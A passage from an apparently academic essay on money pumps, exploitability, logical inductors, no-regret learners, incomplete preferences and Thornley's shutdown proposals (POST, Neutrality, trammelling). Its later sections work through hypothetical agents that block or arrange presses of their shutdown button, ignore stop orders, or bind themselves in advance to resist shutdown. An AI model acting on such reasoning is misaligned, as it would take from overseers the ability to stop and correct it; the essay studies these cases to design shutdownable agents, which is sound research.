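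The reasoner also has to learn patterns faster than anyone can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For large enough n, the reasoner will be almost certain by day n that the program gives one of those outputs for input n, even if running it would take centuries.

### What the reasoner can still get wrong

The criterion allows any mistake the reasoner makes on only finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if someone ruined its beliefs on day 23, for instance by setting every price to zero.

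Losses on those days can be large. In another of their examples, a reasoner that hasn't yet learned how the word "and" works gives a sentence A a probability of 1% and the sentence "A and B" a probability of 12%. A trader could buy A for 1 cent, sell "A and B" for 12 cents, and keep at least 11 cents whichever sentences are true. The reasoner would lose at least $110,000 on a million such trades and still satisfy the criterion.

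The reasoner's owner also can't find out when the mistakes will stop. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price will stay within that margin of $1. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

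Logical induction is more lenient than the cost condition because it counts only unlimited profits as exploitation. A dealer who makes a few hundred dollars and leaves has exploited the agent in the ordinary sense, but not by this criterion. Logical induction is also stricter, because it protects against every polynomial-time trader, including some that would need more computing power than anyone will ever have. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It is valuable mainly as a proof that a reasoner can be safe from a broad class of exploiters without being fully coherent on any particular day.

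### From beliefs to choices

Logical induction doesn't specify how to act, so an agent with excellent probabilities might still pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to choices. In the paper, an agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward.

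The agent is judged against a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by choosing the options it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by an ever-growing total.

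For example, suppose the coffee drinker visits the café every evening with cup A and $10, and the reward is the fraction of the $10 left at the end. The waiter's loop leaves $7, for a reward of 0.7, while refusing every offer earns 1. One hypothesis recommends refusing every offer and predicts a reward of 1. Its prediction is always correct, so the drinker can't go on rejecting it, and must eventually estimate a reward of 1 every evening. Since those estimates can't be too high on average, the actual rewards must also average 1 in the long run. The drinker may still lose money to the loop occasionally, but on a shrinking share of evenings.

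Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if any option guarantees a certain payoff, and the agent can efficiently identify both the option and the payoff, the agent will average at least that much in the long run. They describe the result as immunity to schemes for extracting money.

They also show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets them bid again occasionally in case they have improved.

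The theory has limited implications for preferences. It treats rewards as numbers from the start, so the agent never has to work out whether it prefers A to B. The theory also considers only the reward for the current decision. If each swap of cups were a separate decision, and the drinker received a reward for every cup it liked better than the last, it could go round the loop forever and still satisfy both conditions. The café example protected the drinker by counting the whole evening as one decision and rewarding only the money left at the end.

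The guarantee is also weak against an opponent who can predict the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, any throw can lose, so no option guarantees better than a loss, and an agent that loses every game to a good enough predictor can still meet the standard. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of the standard could require the kind of coherence that logical inductors achieve.

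### Learners and patient sellers

Game theorists have a different standard for agents that learn from repeated play. An agent's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned, if the agent had used it in every round, and what the agent actually earned:

regret = maxᵢ Σₜ r(i, t) − Σₜ r(aₜ, t)

Here r(i, t) is the reward for action i in round t, and aₜ is the action the agent chose. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the rock-heavy player will lose about 250 points over a thousand games. Playing scissors every time would have won 1,000 points, so the player's regret is about 1,250. A no-regret algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. Against this opponent, such an algorithm would soon have switched to scissors.

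A no-regret learner is well protected in zero-sum games. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an opponent can't average more than the value of the game against such a learner in the long run. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, nobody can keep beating it by a fixed margin.

Trade is different, because both sides can gain from it. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) describes a seller who offers the same kind of item in every round. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter, and $1 in the rest. With a fixed price, the seller can expect to earn at most $300 over 1,200 rounds.

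Instead, the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and charges $1 for the next 600. The buyer uses a no-regret algorithm that nearly always picks the action with the best total so far, and keeps a separate total for each of the three values.

| Worth to the buyer | Gain while the item is free | Loss when it costs $1 | When the buyer stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $75 | $75 | After round 800 |
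| 50 cents | $75 | $75 | Not before the end |
| $1 | $150 | $0 | Not before the end |

The seller takes $400. For 200 rounds, the buyer pays $1 even when the item is worth 25 cents, because buying was so profitable in earlier rounds. It still has no regret about those purchases, since never buying at that value would also have earned nothing and always buying would have lost money. A more elaborate version of the scheme lets the seller take almost all the value of the items, about $600 here. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends that result to several buyers.

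The buyer in the simple scheme finishes $150 ahead, so the scheme is a bad bargain for it but not a sure loss. It would have gained another $50 if it had stopped buying the 50-cent items after round 800, as it did with the 25-cent ones. Ordinary regret doesn't measure this missed gain because it compares the buyer's results only with those of doing the same thing throughout. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also compares them with the results the buyer would have had by acting as if the item were worth less to it. Against that algorithm, the seller can't earn more in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

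Calling the original buyer irrational would be harsh because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, the buyer cannot know that the high prices are permanent. Many standard learning algorithms behave as this buyer does, and Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers bidding on Bing behaved much like no-regret learners.

Deng and colleagues found that the same trick works in other games. In one of them, an opponent who announced its strategy in advance could expect to average 0 points a round. It earns about 1 point a round if it instead plays one move for the first half of the game and another for the second, because the learner is still choosing based on totals from the first half. A learner is safe from this if it has only two actions or if it has no swap regret, which means that for each action it took, no other action would have done much better in the same rounds.

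Even that learner has no protection against a firm bargainer. If a seller always asks £99 for the desk, a buyer who would pay up to £100 will learn that paying £99 is better than going without. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can always do about as well against a no-regret learner as it could by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner respond.

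Steering learners can also be difficult. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the opponent does worse than this. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that some no-regret learners can make the opponent fall short even if it knows the learner's payoffs. The shortfall keeps growing with the number of rounds, though less than proportionally. In all these cases the learner defends itself by learning in a better way and doesn't need to change its preferences.

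### When searching gets cheaper

An agent can become exploitable without changing. If the chair dealer could use an AI system to search for cycles at a cost of $50 instead of $2,000, the expected costs would fall to $110, below the unchanged expected takings of $150. Wang, Politi and colleagues found that automated search already works on negotiating agents.

Exploiters can also share what they find, and Kellin Pelrine's wins at Go show that copying an attack can take far less work than discovering it. A dealer who read about the chair cycle online would not have to pay for a search and could expect to make $360 in 20 loops.

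Many companies may use agents built on the same model, and those agents may share a weakness. If a thousand of them had the chair cycle, a search costing $2,000 with a 25% chance of success would be worth about $90,000 to a dealer who could trade with them all. A developer who checks the cost condition for one customer at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that a weakness is harmless.

Search that takes few resources helps defenders too, since a developer can look for the cycle before any dealer does. Better accounting also helps. If each company noticed its losses after two loops instead of 20, a dealer who already knew about the cycle would make only $36 from each company, which might make the scheme unprofitable without changing the agents' preferences.

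The formal guarantees also depend on the adversary's resources. Logical induction offers no protection from traders that need more than polynomial time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, their agent needs more computing time than the limit set for the hypotheses it covers, though the extra factor can grow arbitrarily slowly. An agent that is safe now may therefore need more computing power to stay safe if its adversaries gain more.

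### How far the standard leads towards coherence

Stronger adversaries push an agent's beliefs towards coherence. A logical inductor becomes fully coherent in the limit even if its traders are restricted to polynomial time, and more powerful traders would make its beliefs fit more patterns. But traders with unlimited computing power would again require it to know every logical fact, which no program can do. Similarly, in the theory of choices, no program can cover every computable hypothesis. Real agents' beliefs can therefore keep getting more coherent without becoming fully coherent.

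No matching result exists for preferences, because these theories take dollars or rewards as given. As search takes less computation and trading costs fall, more cycles become worth exploiting, but only among things that somebody can trade with the agent. Even an adversary with unlimited computing power can't exploit an agent's circular preferences about the order of the planets unless it can move planets. An agent can also refuse losing trades, and it can keep preferential gaps if it has a suitable rule for choosing.

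An agent that is secure against adversaries with limited resources could also keep a disposition to defer. If a company tells its purchasing agent to stop, the agent gives up the rest of its task, but a dealer gains nothing unless it can forge the order or profit from the interruption. A logical inductor can likewise have any goal, including obedience.

The theory of choices leaves less room for an agent that stops when told to. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0.4 for obeying an order to stop, and it often receives such orders. One hypothesis recommends ignoring the order and predicts a reward of 1. If the agent could disobey and still earn that reward, it would have to ignore nearly all such orders to meet the theory's standard. If ignoring an order earned 0 instead, the agent would learn to obey, but it would still have to test disobedience occasionally because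 the hypothesis would keep predicting 1. A designer can prevent even these tests with software that halts the agent whatever it chooses.

How much one decision covers also matters. An agent that considers only its current reward has no reason to prevent an instruction that would arrive during a later decision. But the coffee drinker was safe from the waiter only because one decision covered the whole evening. Longer decisions protect an agent from longer money pumps. If the rewards favour finishing, longer decisions also give the agent more reason to prevent anyone from stopping it partway through.

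## How agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses

An agent that has no preference between two things might swap one for the other and then pay to swap back. It can avoid this loss without ranking the two things by following a rule about which swaps to make. Philosophers disagree about whether following such a rule is rational, but a developer who only wants the agent to keep its money may not need to settle that.

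### Eggs, albums and exchange rates

An agent has a preferential gap between A and B, written A ∥ B, if neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A. In Thornley's example, the choice is between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and neither an extra dollar nor a dollar less with the egg settles it. An extra million dollars probably would, but a gap only has to persist through some changes.

A gap is also different from a comparison the agent hasn't made yet. *Money-Pump Arguments* likens complete preferences to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers without having every sum stored. A diner who has never compared two dishes has no gap between them if a moment's thought would produce a ranking or a tie.

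An agent's preferences naturally have gaps when it cares about several things and has no exact exchange rate between them. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to score chairs out of 10 for comfort and durability, and to give comfort a weight somewhere between 40% and 60%. One chair scores 10 for comfort and 0 for durability, and another scores the reverse. The comfortable chair loses 4 to 6 at the lowest weight for comfort and wins 6 to 4 at the highest, so the agent can't rank the two. If the maker raises the comfortable chair's durability to 1, that chair loses 4.6 to 6 or wins 6.4 to 4. The agent still can't rank it against the durable chair, although it beats its old version at every weight.

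In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No single utility function can describe preferences like these. If having no preference meant having equal utilities, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal utilities, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

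### Paying to get the egg back

Suppose an agent owns the egg, and a dealer announces two offers in advance. The agent can swap the egg for the album. If it does, it can then swap the album back for the egg by paying a $1 fee. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar less A⁻. The agent's preferences are:

A ≻ A⁻, A ∥ B, B ∥ A⁻

The agent can accept the first offer without going against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. It can accept the second offer on the same terms. If it accepts both, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less, when it could have kept the egg for free.

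This is the standard money pump for completeness, and it is non-forcing because the agent could just as well refuse either offer. If the agent flips a coin whenever it has no preference, it has a 50% chance of keeping the egg, a 25% chance of ending up with the album, and a 25% chance of losing the dollar. Gustafsson considers this an implausible way to exploit someone, since the dealer may end up just trading an album for an egg.

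A dealer who is happy to own either item could make more money by repeating the offers. The coin-flipping agent would take two offers on average to give up the egg and two more to buy it back, so it would lose about $100 over 400 offers. An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore needs a better rule than flipping a coin.

An agent can also miss a gain. Suppose the dealer instead offers to swap the album for the agent's egg, and then to take back the album in return for the egg and an extra dollar (A⁺). An agent that refuses the first swap keeps the egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar. It has lost nothing it had, but it has still followed a dominated strategy.

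### Rules for choosing without a ranking

Wentworth has suggested a very simple rule, that an agent should trade only for something it prefers to what it already has. The egg's owner would then refuse the album, so it would avoid the sure loss of paying the fee. But it would also refuse the album when that swap leads to the egg and an extra dollar, and so miss a sure gain.

The coffee drinker could reason backwards because it knew what it would do at the last offer. The egg's owner doesn't know, since it has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar. Gustafsson proposes a precautionary rule for such cases. Roughly, the agent should avoid a choice that might leave it with something worse than the alternative and can't leave it with anything better. Swapping the egg for the album might lead to the egg less a dollar and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg, so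 the agent keeps the egg. In the version with the extra dollar, swapping might lead to something the agent prefers to the egg and can't lead to anything worse, so the agent swaps.

An agent can also use resolute choice, which means choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it. It compares the egg, the album and the egg less a dollar, discards the last, and follows a plan that leads to one of the others. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that someone who sticks to plans can avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility, but calls the psychological feasibility of doing so a fundamental problem. A program can store its plan in a file, but the plan is harder to compute, because a resolute agent can't ignore everything outside the part of the problem it is working on, as an agent that works backwards from the last choice can.

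Under Thornley's rule, an agent remembers which options it has turned down and never later chooses anything it considers worse than one of them. After giving up the egg, it won't take the egg less a dollar, so it ends up with the egg or the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it has none between the album and the egg less a dollar. The rule alone doesn't ensure that the agent gets the extra dollar, since an agent that keeps the egg hasn't turned down anything better. Thornley later proposed a fuller version, the Caprice Rule, under which an agent that foresees the extra dollar makes at least the first swap.

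| Rule when there is no preference | If the egg comes back for a $1 fee | If the egg comes back with an extra $1 | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | May lose $1 | May miss $1 | Nothing |
| Trade only for something preferred | Keeps the egg | Misses $1 | Nothing |
| Look ahead with precaution | Keeps the egg | Gets the album, or the egg and $1 | Foresight |
| Follow a fixed plan | Has the egg or the album | Gets the album, or the egg and $1 | Foresight and a plan it sticks to |
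| Never take anything worse than a rejected option | Has the egg or the album | May miss $1 | Memory |

### Petersen's rule and its guarantees

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves results for every finite series of choices of a certain kind. General results like these are needed because two short series of offers can't show that a rule is safe in general. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss, which makes it safe from forcing pumps. It is opportunistic if it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it, which makes it safe from non-forcing pumps too. An agent with both properties is invulnerable. The coin-flipping owner is unexploitable, because its preferences don't compel it to pay the dealer, but it isn't opportunistic.

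Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has three steps:

1. Consider every plan that is still available, and discard any plan whose result you like less than another's.
2. Discard any plan that you consider exactly as good as one you have discarded.
3. If several plans remain, discard any that was unacceptable at an earlier choice, provided another remaining plan was acceptable then.

To put this in symbols, let Ω(n) be the plans available at choice n, and let M(Ω(n)) be those that survive the first two steps. The agent may follow plan p at choice n if and only if:

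(a) p ∈ M(Ω(n)), and

(b) there is no q ∈ M(Ω(n)) and earlier choice m such that q ∈ M(Ω(m)) and p ∉ M(Ω(m)).

When the dealer charges a fee, the acceptable results at the first offer are A and B. If the agent swaps, both B and A⁻ satisfy condition (a) at the second offer. But B was acceptable at the first offer and A⁻ wasn't, so condition (b) excludes A⁻. When the dealer adds a dollar instead, the acceptable results at the first offer are B and A⁺, so the agent must make the first swap and can then keep the album or trade it in. Condition (b) only narrows the choice among acceptable plans, so it never makes the agent act against a preference.

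The first results assume that the agent faces a known series of offers with no element of chance. Petersen proves that even a short-sighted agent is unexploitable if it applies the first two steps to each offer as it comes. To be opportunistic as well, the agent needs foresight and the third step. An agent that follows the full rule, choosing its favourite plan afresh at every offer, can end up with any result that was acceptable at the start, but no others.

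This also holds under uncertainty, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A coin toss that decides whether the dealer comes back meets this condition, but a dealer who can predict the agent and comes back only if the agent is going to pay violates it.

Agents that reason backwards don't need the condition, but they need a way to handle choices where they have no preference. They can solve the whole problem once for each option at such a choice, then compare the solutions. Petersen proves that this isn't enough if the agent uses only the first two steps of the rule. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has a gap between A and C. It first chooses between taking A and moving on to a choice between B and C. If it expects to pick C, it may move on, because it doesn't prefer A to C. But if it considered all three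 options together, it would discard B for being worse than A, and then C for being as good as B, leaving only A. With the full rule, backward reasoning makes the agent opportunistic under certainty and uncertainty, even against a dealer who can predict it.

Under uncertainty, the agent is guaranteed to avoid plans that are sure to lose, but it can still lose through bad luck. For example, the egg's owner may swap in the hope of getting the extra dollar, and the dealer may never return. Agents with complete preferences can also be unlucky, as when one buys a losing lottery ticket.

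These theorems answer the claim that agents with gaps must be liable to follow dominated strategies, at least for agents that meet the following assumptions:

- The agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it strictly prefers one option to the next and likes every other option at least as much as the one after it. The coffee drinker can't use the rule because it prefers another cup to every cup, so the first step would discard all three.
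- The agent can look ahead. It knows the possible offers and has probabilities for any that depend on chance. Only the result about short-sighted agents does without this.
- The agent remembers what was acceptable earlier, or has a plan that serves the same purpose. Otherwise the album and the egg less a dollar look equally good at the second offer.
- Its preferences stay the same throughout. Someone who loves albums on Monday and eggs on Tuesday can pay to swap back with no gap at all.

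Transitivity isn't one of the listed assumptions, although any agent with transitive preferences satisfies the first. Petersen also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities, which simplifies the mathematics.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson thinks incomplete preferences are irrational, and he gives a money pump against agents who have them. The pump is forcing if the agent takes precautions. Suppose the gap between the egg and the album remains when a dollar or two is added to either one. The agent owns the egg, and the dealer announces four offers. The dealing stops if the agent accepts one.

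1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the egg for free. But a cautious agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it has no preference between keeping the egg and paying $1 for the album, so it might pay. Refusing the third offer risks paying $1 for an album it could have had for free, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it is then choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2 instead of $1, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1, so it accepts the first offer and pays $1.

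The agent pays only because it is cautious, so Gustafsson has to show that caution is a requirement of rationality. The argument goes back to the dealer who charges a fee to return the egg:

1. Knowingly paying for something you could have kept for free is irrational.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational, assuming the agent's beliefs and preferences aren't.
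3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. At the second offer the original deal has gone, like any sunk cost, so paying a dollar to get the egg back isn't irrational. The mistake must be the first swap.
4. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the album.

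Other philosophers, including Gustafsson's co-author Elga, still build on this argument. Elga and Gustafsson cite it for agents with incomplete preferences, and use their own money pump against agents with complete preferences.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. It lets the agent remember everything but not treat the past as relevant, so *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post about Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences, isn't quite fair when it asks why the agent should have no memory. But Thornley's rule and Petersen's both use the past to settle choices that preferences leave open, and an agent following either one never pays in the four-offer pump. It either takes the album at the third offer or refuses every offer, and neither goes against its preferences.

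Gustafsson anticipates the reply that an agent could follow its original plan for as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. Gustafsson accepts that the case for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but doesn't think it does. Suppose the agent reaches the fourth offer having planned to keep the egg. Its only reason for ruling out paying $1 for the album was that it could have had the album for free. That is no longer possible, so paying wouldn't be irrational.

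This is a reasonable view of what a person may do at the fourth offer, but a poor reason to expect a well-designed program to pay the dealer. The program only needs to follow its plan reliably, and even Gustafsson doesn't say that keeping the egg at the fourth offer would be irrational. Gustafsson does hold that the agent should pay at the start, even if it is certain how it will choose later, as long as the later choice isn't rationally required. A developer could accept this and still prefer the program that ends up with the egg and the dollar.

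The pump also assumes that gaps are symmetrical. Gustafsson argues that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it should also remain when the other is made slightly worse instead, because the difficulty of comparing them is the same on both sides. Many gaps are symmetrical, but a trained system's gaps don't have to be.

### What an observer can infer

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for predicting AI behaviour. He doesn't develop this suspicion, but he defines a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another, which suggests how an argument might go. If an agent gives up the egg for the album, and then always refuses to pay a dollar to get the egg back, an observer could say that it prefers the album to the egg minus a dollar. On this view, the agent avoids the loss by acting as if it had the preference it was supposed to lack.

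Gustafsson makes the related point that if people have to revise their preferences to escape a money pump, that is evidence against the preferences they started with.

But the agent's refusal depends on its history. If the same agent had owned the album from the start and had never turned down the egg, it might well pay a dollar to swap. A single preference between the album and the egg less a dollar can't describe both cases. The observer could describe the outcomes more finely and say that the agent prefers the album to the egg less a dollar when it has already turned down the egg. That accounts for both cases, but it brings back the problem that any behaviour fits some utility function if the outcomes are described finely enough.

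Bales and Thornley also ask different questions. Bales wants a useful model of how an AI behaves, while Thornley wants to know whether the AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. An agent could follow Thornley's rule and still become more predictable with every option it turns down. The problem of trammelling is whether such an agent would end up acting as if it had complete preferences.

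### An agent that doesn't know what is coming

A purchasing agent rarely gets a list of the dealer's future offers. Thornley has become less sure that it is reasonable to assume advanced AI will know the trades in advance. Without that assumption, even the simple loop of three swaps leaves the coffee drinker with a sure loss, so dropping it may strengthen the case for expecting AI systems to have transitive preferences.

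It gives much less support to completeness, because an agent needs only memory to follow the rule against choosing anything worse than an option it has rejected. The egg's owner can give up the egg without knowing what will happen next and still refuse to pay the dealer a dollar to get it back.

The rule won't make the agent refuse improvements either. Suppose it now has the album and is offered a painting it prefers to the album. The painting can't be worse than the egg it turned down. If it were, the agent would prefer the egg to the painting and the painting to the album, so by transitivity it would prefer the egg to the album, which it doesn't. The agent can therefore accept every improvement, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has. But if the album burns and only things worse than the egg are left, the rule forbids all of them, and the agent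 has to choose the best that remains.

The coffee drinker could use the same rule, but after swapping cup A for cup C, it would have to refuse cup B because it considers B worse than A, even though it prefers B to C. Memory lets both agents avoid paying to end up where they started, but only the egg's owner can do this without acting against its preferences.

Not knowing about future offers matters more for securing gains than for avoiding losses. If the agent has no idea that the dealer might return the egg with an extra dollar, it cannot make the first swap for that reason. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of this offer, and would accept it, then swapping gives it an even chance of ending up with the album or with the egg plus a dollar. It may well have no preference between that gamble and the egg, in which case keeping the egg is not a mistake by its own standards, even if the dealer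 would in fact have made the offer.

Wentworth objects that small, fully known sets of offers are a poor model of the world, where agents have many more opportunities to trade. If the extra dollar usually came with one particular swap, a developer could raise the agent's average earnings by training it to always make that swap. This training would add a preference that helps the agent collect likely gains but isn't necessary for avoiding sure losses.

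The theorems also assume that the agent always follows the rule, which a trained model may not do. If it failed to follow the rule 5% of the time, a dealer who made the $1 offer a thousand times could expect to collect about $50. A dealer could also wait until the agent had lost its record of giving up the egg, just as the Stockholm café's agent lost track of its orders.

A permanent record of trades would help here, as it would for the agent that quotes two prices for one train ticket. But if the dealer returns a slightly chipped egg instead of charging a fee, the software also needs access to the agent's preference for an intact egg over a chipped one.

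## Whether avoiding sure losses completes an agent's preferences

A preferential gap between stopping and carrying on helps a principal only if the gap lasts. The egg's owner can avoid sure losses without ranking the egg and the album, but an agent that makes thousands of trades might do better by ranking such options in advance. If it also ranked stopping against carrying on, it could again have a reason to interfere with its own shutdown.

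### The shutdown theorem

Thornley's theorem is about an agent with a shutdown button that a person may press. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. It will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects to get after a press. Even a tiny preference is enough, because the theorem assumes that interfering has no downside for the agent.

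In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists six assumptions behind this result. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers higher chances of better results, and doesn't mind moving probability between results it is indifferent about. It reasons backwards from later choices. It cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not the interference itself.

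Thorstad doubts the last assumption. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent might prefer to carry on, but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The agent also learns from the request that carrying on may be harmful. This is a good reason not to read the theorem as a forecast about every AI system. But Thornley wants a safeguard in case developers fail to make an agent care about such requests, and the theorem does apply to an agent that doesn't care about them.

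### How a gap removes the motive

Thornley's essay *The Shutdown Problem* proposes getting round the theorem by training agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's working life, and its length is the time until shutdown. Such a purchasing agent would prefer stopping at noon with £50 saved to stopping at noon with £40 saved. But it would have no preference between stopping at noon with £40 saved and stopping at five with £90 saved, and adding £10 to either amount wouldn't create one. This pattern is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

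An agent with no preference between shutdown times might choose at random, and so block its shutdown button half the time. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that outside training, an agent never chooses between guaranteed shutdown times. Whatever it does, it has some chance of stopping at noon and some chance of stopping at five. Blocking the button only changes those chances, and it takes effort. A customer who has no preference between the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the spin, and the agent has no more reason to spend effort making a late shutdown more likely.

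Thornley calls this condition Neutrality, and called a similar one Timestep Dominance in earlier work. Neutrality applies to two options with the same possible shutdown times. If the first is at least as good as the second at each of those times, and better at one or more, the agent chooses the first.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell begin their objection with an agent that will get many chances to trade. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that makes a trade only if no member objects. Each member has a complete ranking. In the pizza example, one member ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, and the other ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom.

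Suppose there is a 60% chance that the agent will have a mushroom pizza and an offer to swap it for anchovy, and a 40% chance that it will have anchovy and an offer to swap it for pepperoni. One member objects to each swap, so the agent ends up with mushroom 60% of the time and anchovy 40% of the time.

The members can do better by signing a contract in advance. They agree to accept every offer of pepperoni and two thirds of the offers of anchovy.

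| Final pizza | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 60% | 20% |
| Anchovy | 40% | 40% |
| Pepperoni | 0% | 40% |

The chance of anchovy is unchanged, and 40 percentage points have moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which both members prefer. But the contract has also filled the gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent now reliably takes pepperoni over anchovy, as if it preferred pepperoni, and tosses a weighted coin between anchovy and mushroom, as if it were indifferent.

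A contract could cover the shutdown button too. Suppose the purchasing agent will get either a big job or a small one tomorrow, with equal probability, and the company has a 50% chance of stopping it halfway through either. A big job is worth 10 finished and nothing half-finished, while a small job is worth 4 finished and 3 half-finished. One member of the committee cares only about days when the agent finishes, and the other only about days when the company stops it. They could agree to block the button during a big job and get someone to press it during a small one, so the agent would still be stopped half the time but would decide when. The average value of a finished day would rise from 7 to 10, and that of an interrupted day from 1.5 to 3.

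### What the contracts leave open

Such contracts depend on knowing which offers are likely. Suppose an agent must choose between the egg and the album. There is a 50% chance that a dealer would later give it the egg and a dollar in return for the album, and a 50% chance that a dealer would give it the album and a dollar in return for the egg. If the agent picks the egg with probability p, its chance of missing an extra dollar is

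0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, so a fixed preference wouldn't help. If the first dealer were 60% likely, always picking the album would cut the chance to 40%. Real markets do have patterns like this, so the objection has some force, but it gives no reason to expect every gap to close.

Petersen replies that an agent can choose something without preferring it. An agent that may take either the album or the egg with an extra dollar might pick the album today and the egg tomorrow. Petersen counts an agent as trammelled if the set of options it may choose gets smaller as it makes choices. On this definition, an agent that follows Petersen's rule isn't trammelled if it knows what offers are possible, even if chance decides which ones it gets. It doesn't mind which of its acceptable options it gets, so it has no reason to give anything up to improve its odds of getting one of them.

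This is less reassuring to the person at the button, because an agent that happens to pick a plan to block the button, and sticks to it, is as hard to stop as one that preferred the plan all along. Petersen's result therefore helps only when combined with a condition such as Neutrality, which rules out from the start any plan that sacrifices something to block the button.

Trammelling can happen when the agent meets options it didn't know about, but Petersen argues that it has limits. The rule against taking anything worse than a rejected option gives an idea of why. After giving up the egg for the album, the agent can still take the egg with an extra dollar, or a painting it can't rank against the egg, because neither is worse than the egg.

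### Leaving or blocking the button

Thornley's own reply is that trammelling can give an agent a preference where it had none but can't overturn one it already has, and that a neutral agent already prefers not to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips can either leave its shutdown button alone or block it. Blocking it takes effort that would otherwise have made one more paperclip in the first hour.

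| | Leave | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after one hour | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 0 paperclips |
| Shutdown after two hours | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips blocks the button. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it is shut down after one hour, and 3 instead of 2 if it is shut down after two, so it leaves the button alone. It could complete its preferences by deciding that more paperclips are always better, however long they take, and maximizing the expected number. But it would then block the button, even though it already preferred to leave it alone.

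Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the utility it expects at each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. Leave scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Block scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent still doesn't interfere. It can rank any two options that leave the same shutdown times possible, and Thornley argues that outside training a competent agent will only face choices between such options. In practice, then, its preferences are complete. It still isn't coherent, because its preferences violate independence.

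That exposes the purchasing agent to a different loss. Before it knows which job is coming, it prefers the contract about the button, because the contract improves both finished and interrupted days. Once it knows the job is big, it won't pay anything to block the button. Thornley calls the first preference "managing the news" and points out that the agent can act on that preference only by binding itself in advance, for example by building a robot to do the blocking.

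Thornley expects that binding will usually be too expensive, and that people would notice if an agent used the cheapest way of doing it. In one of Thornley's examples, a $1 cost deters an agent that hopes to make an extra $3. But the same cost wouldn't always deter an agent. If the contract about the button cost 1 every day, finished days would still average 9 instead of 7, and interrupted days 2 instead of 1.5.

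### When resistance costs nothing

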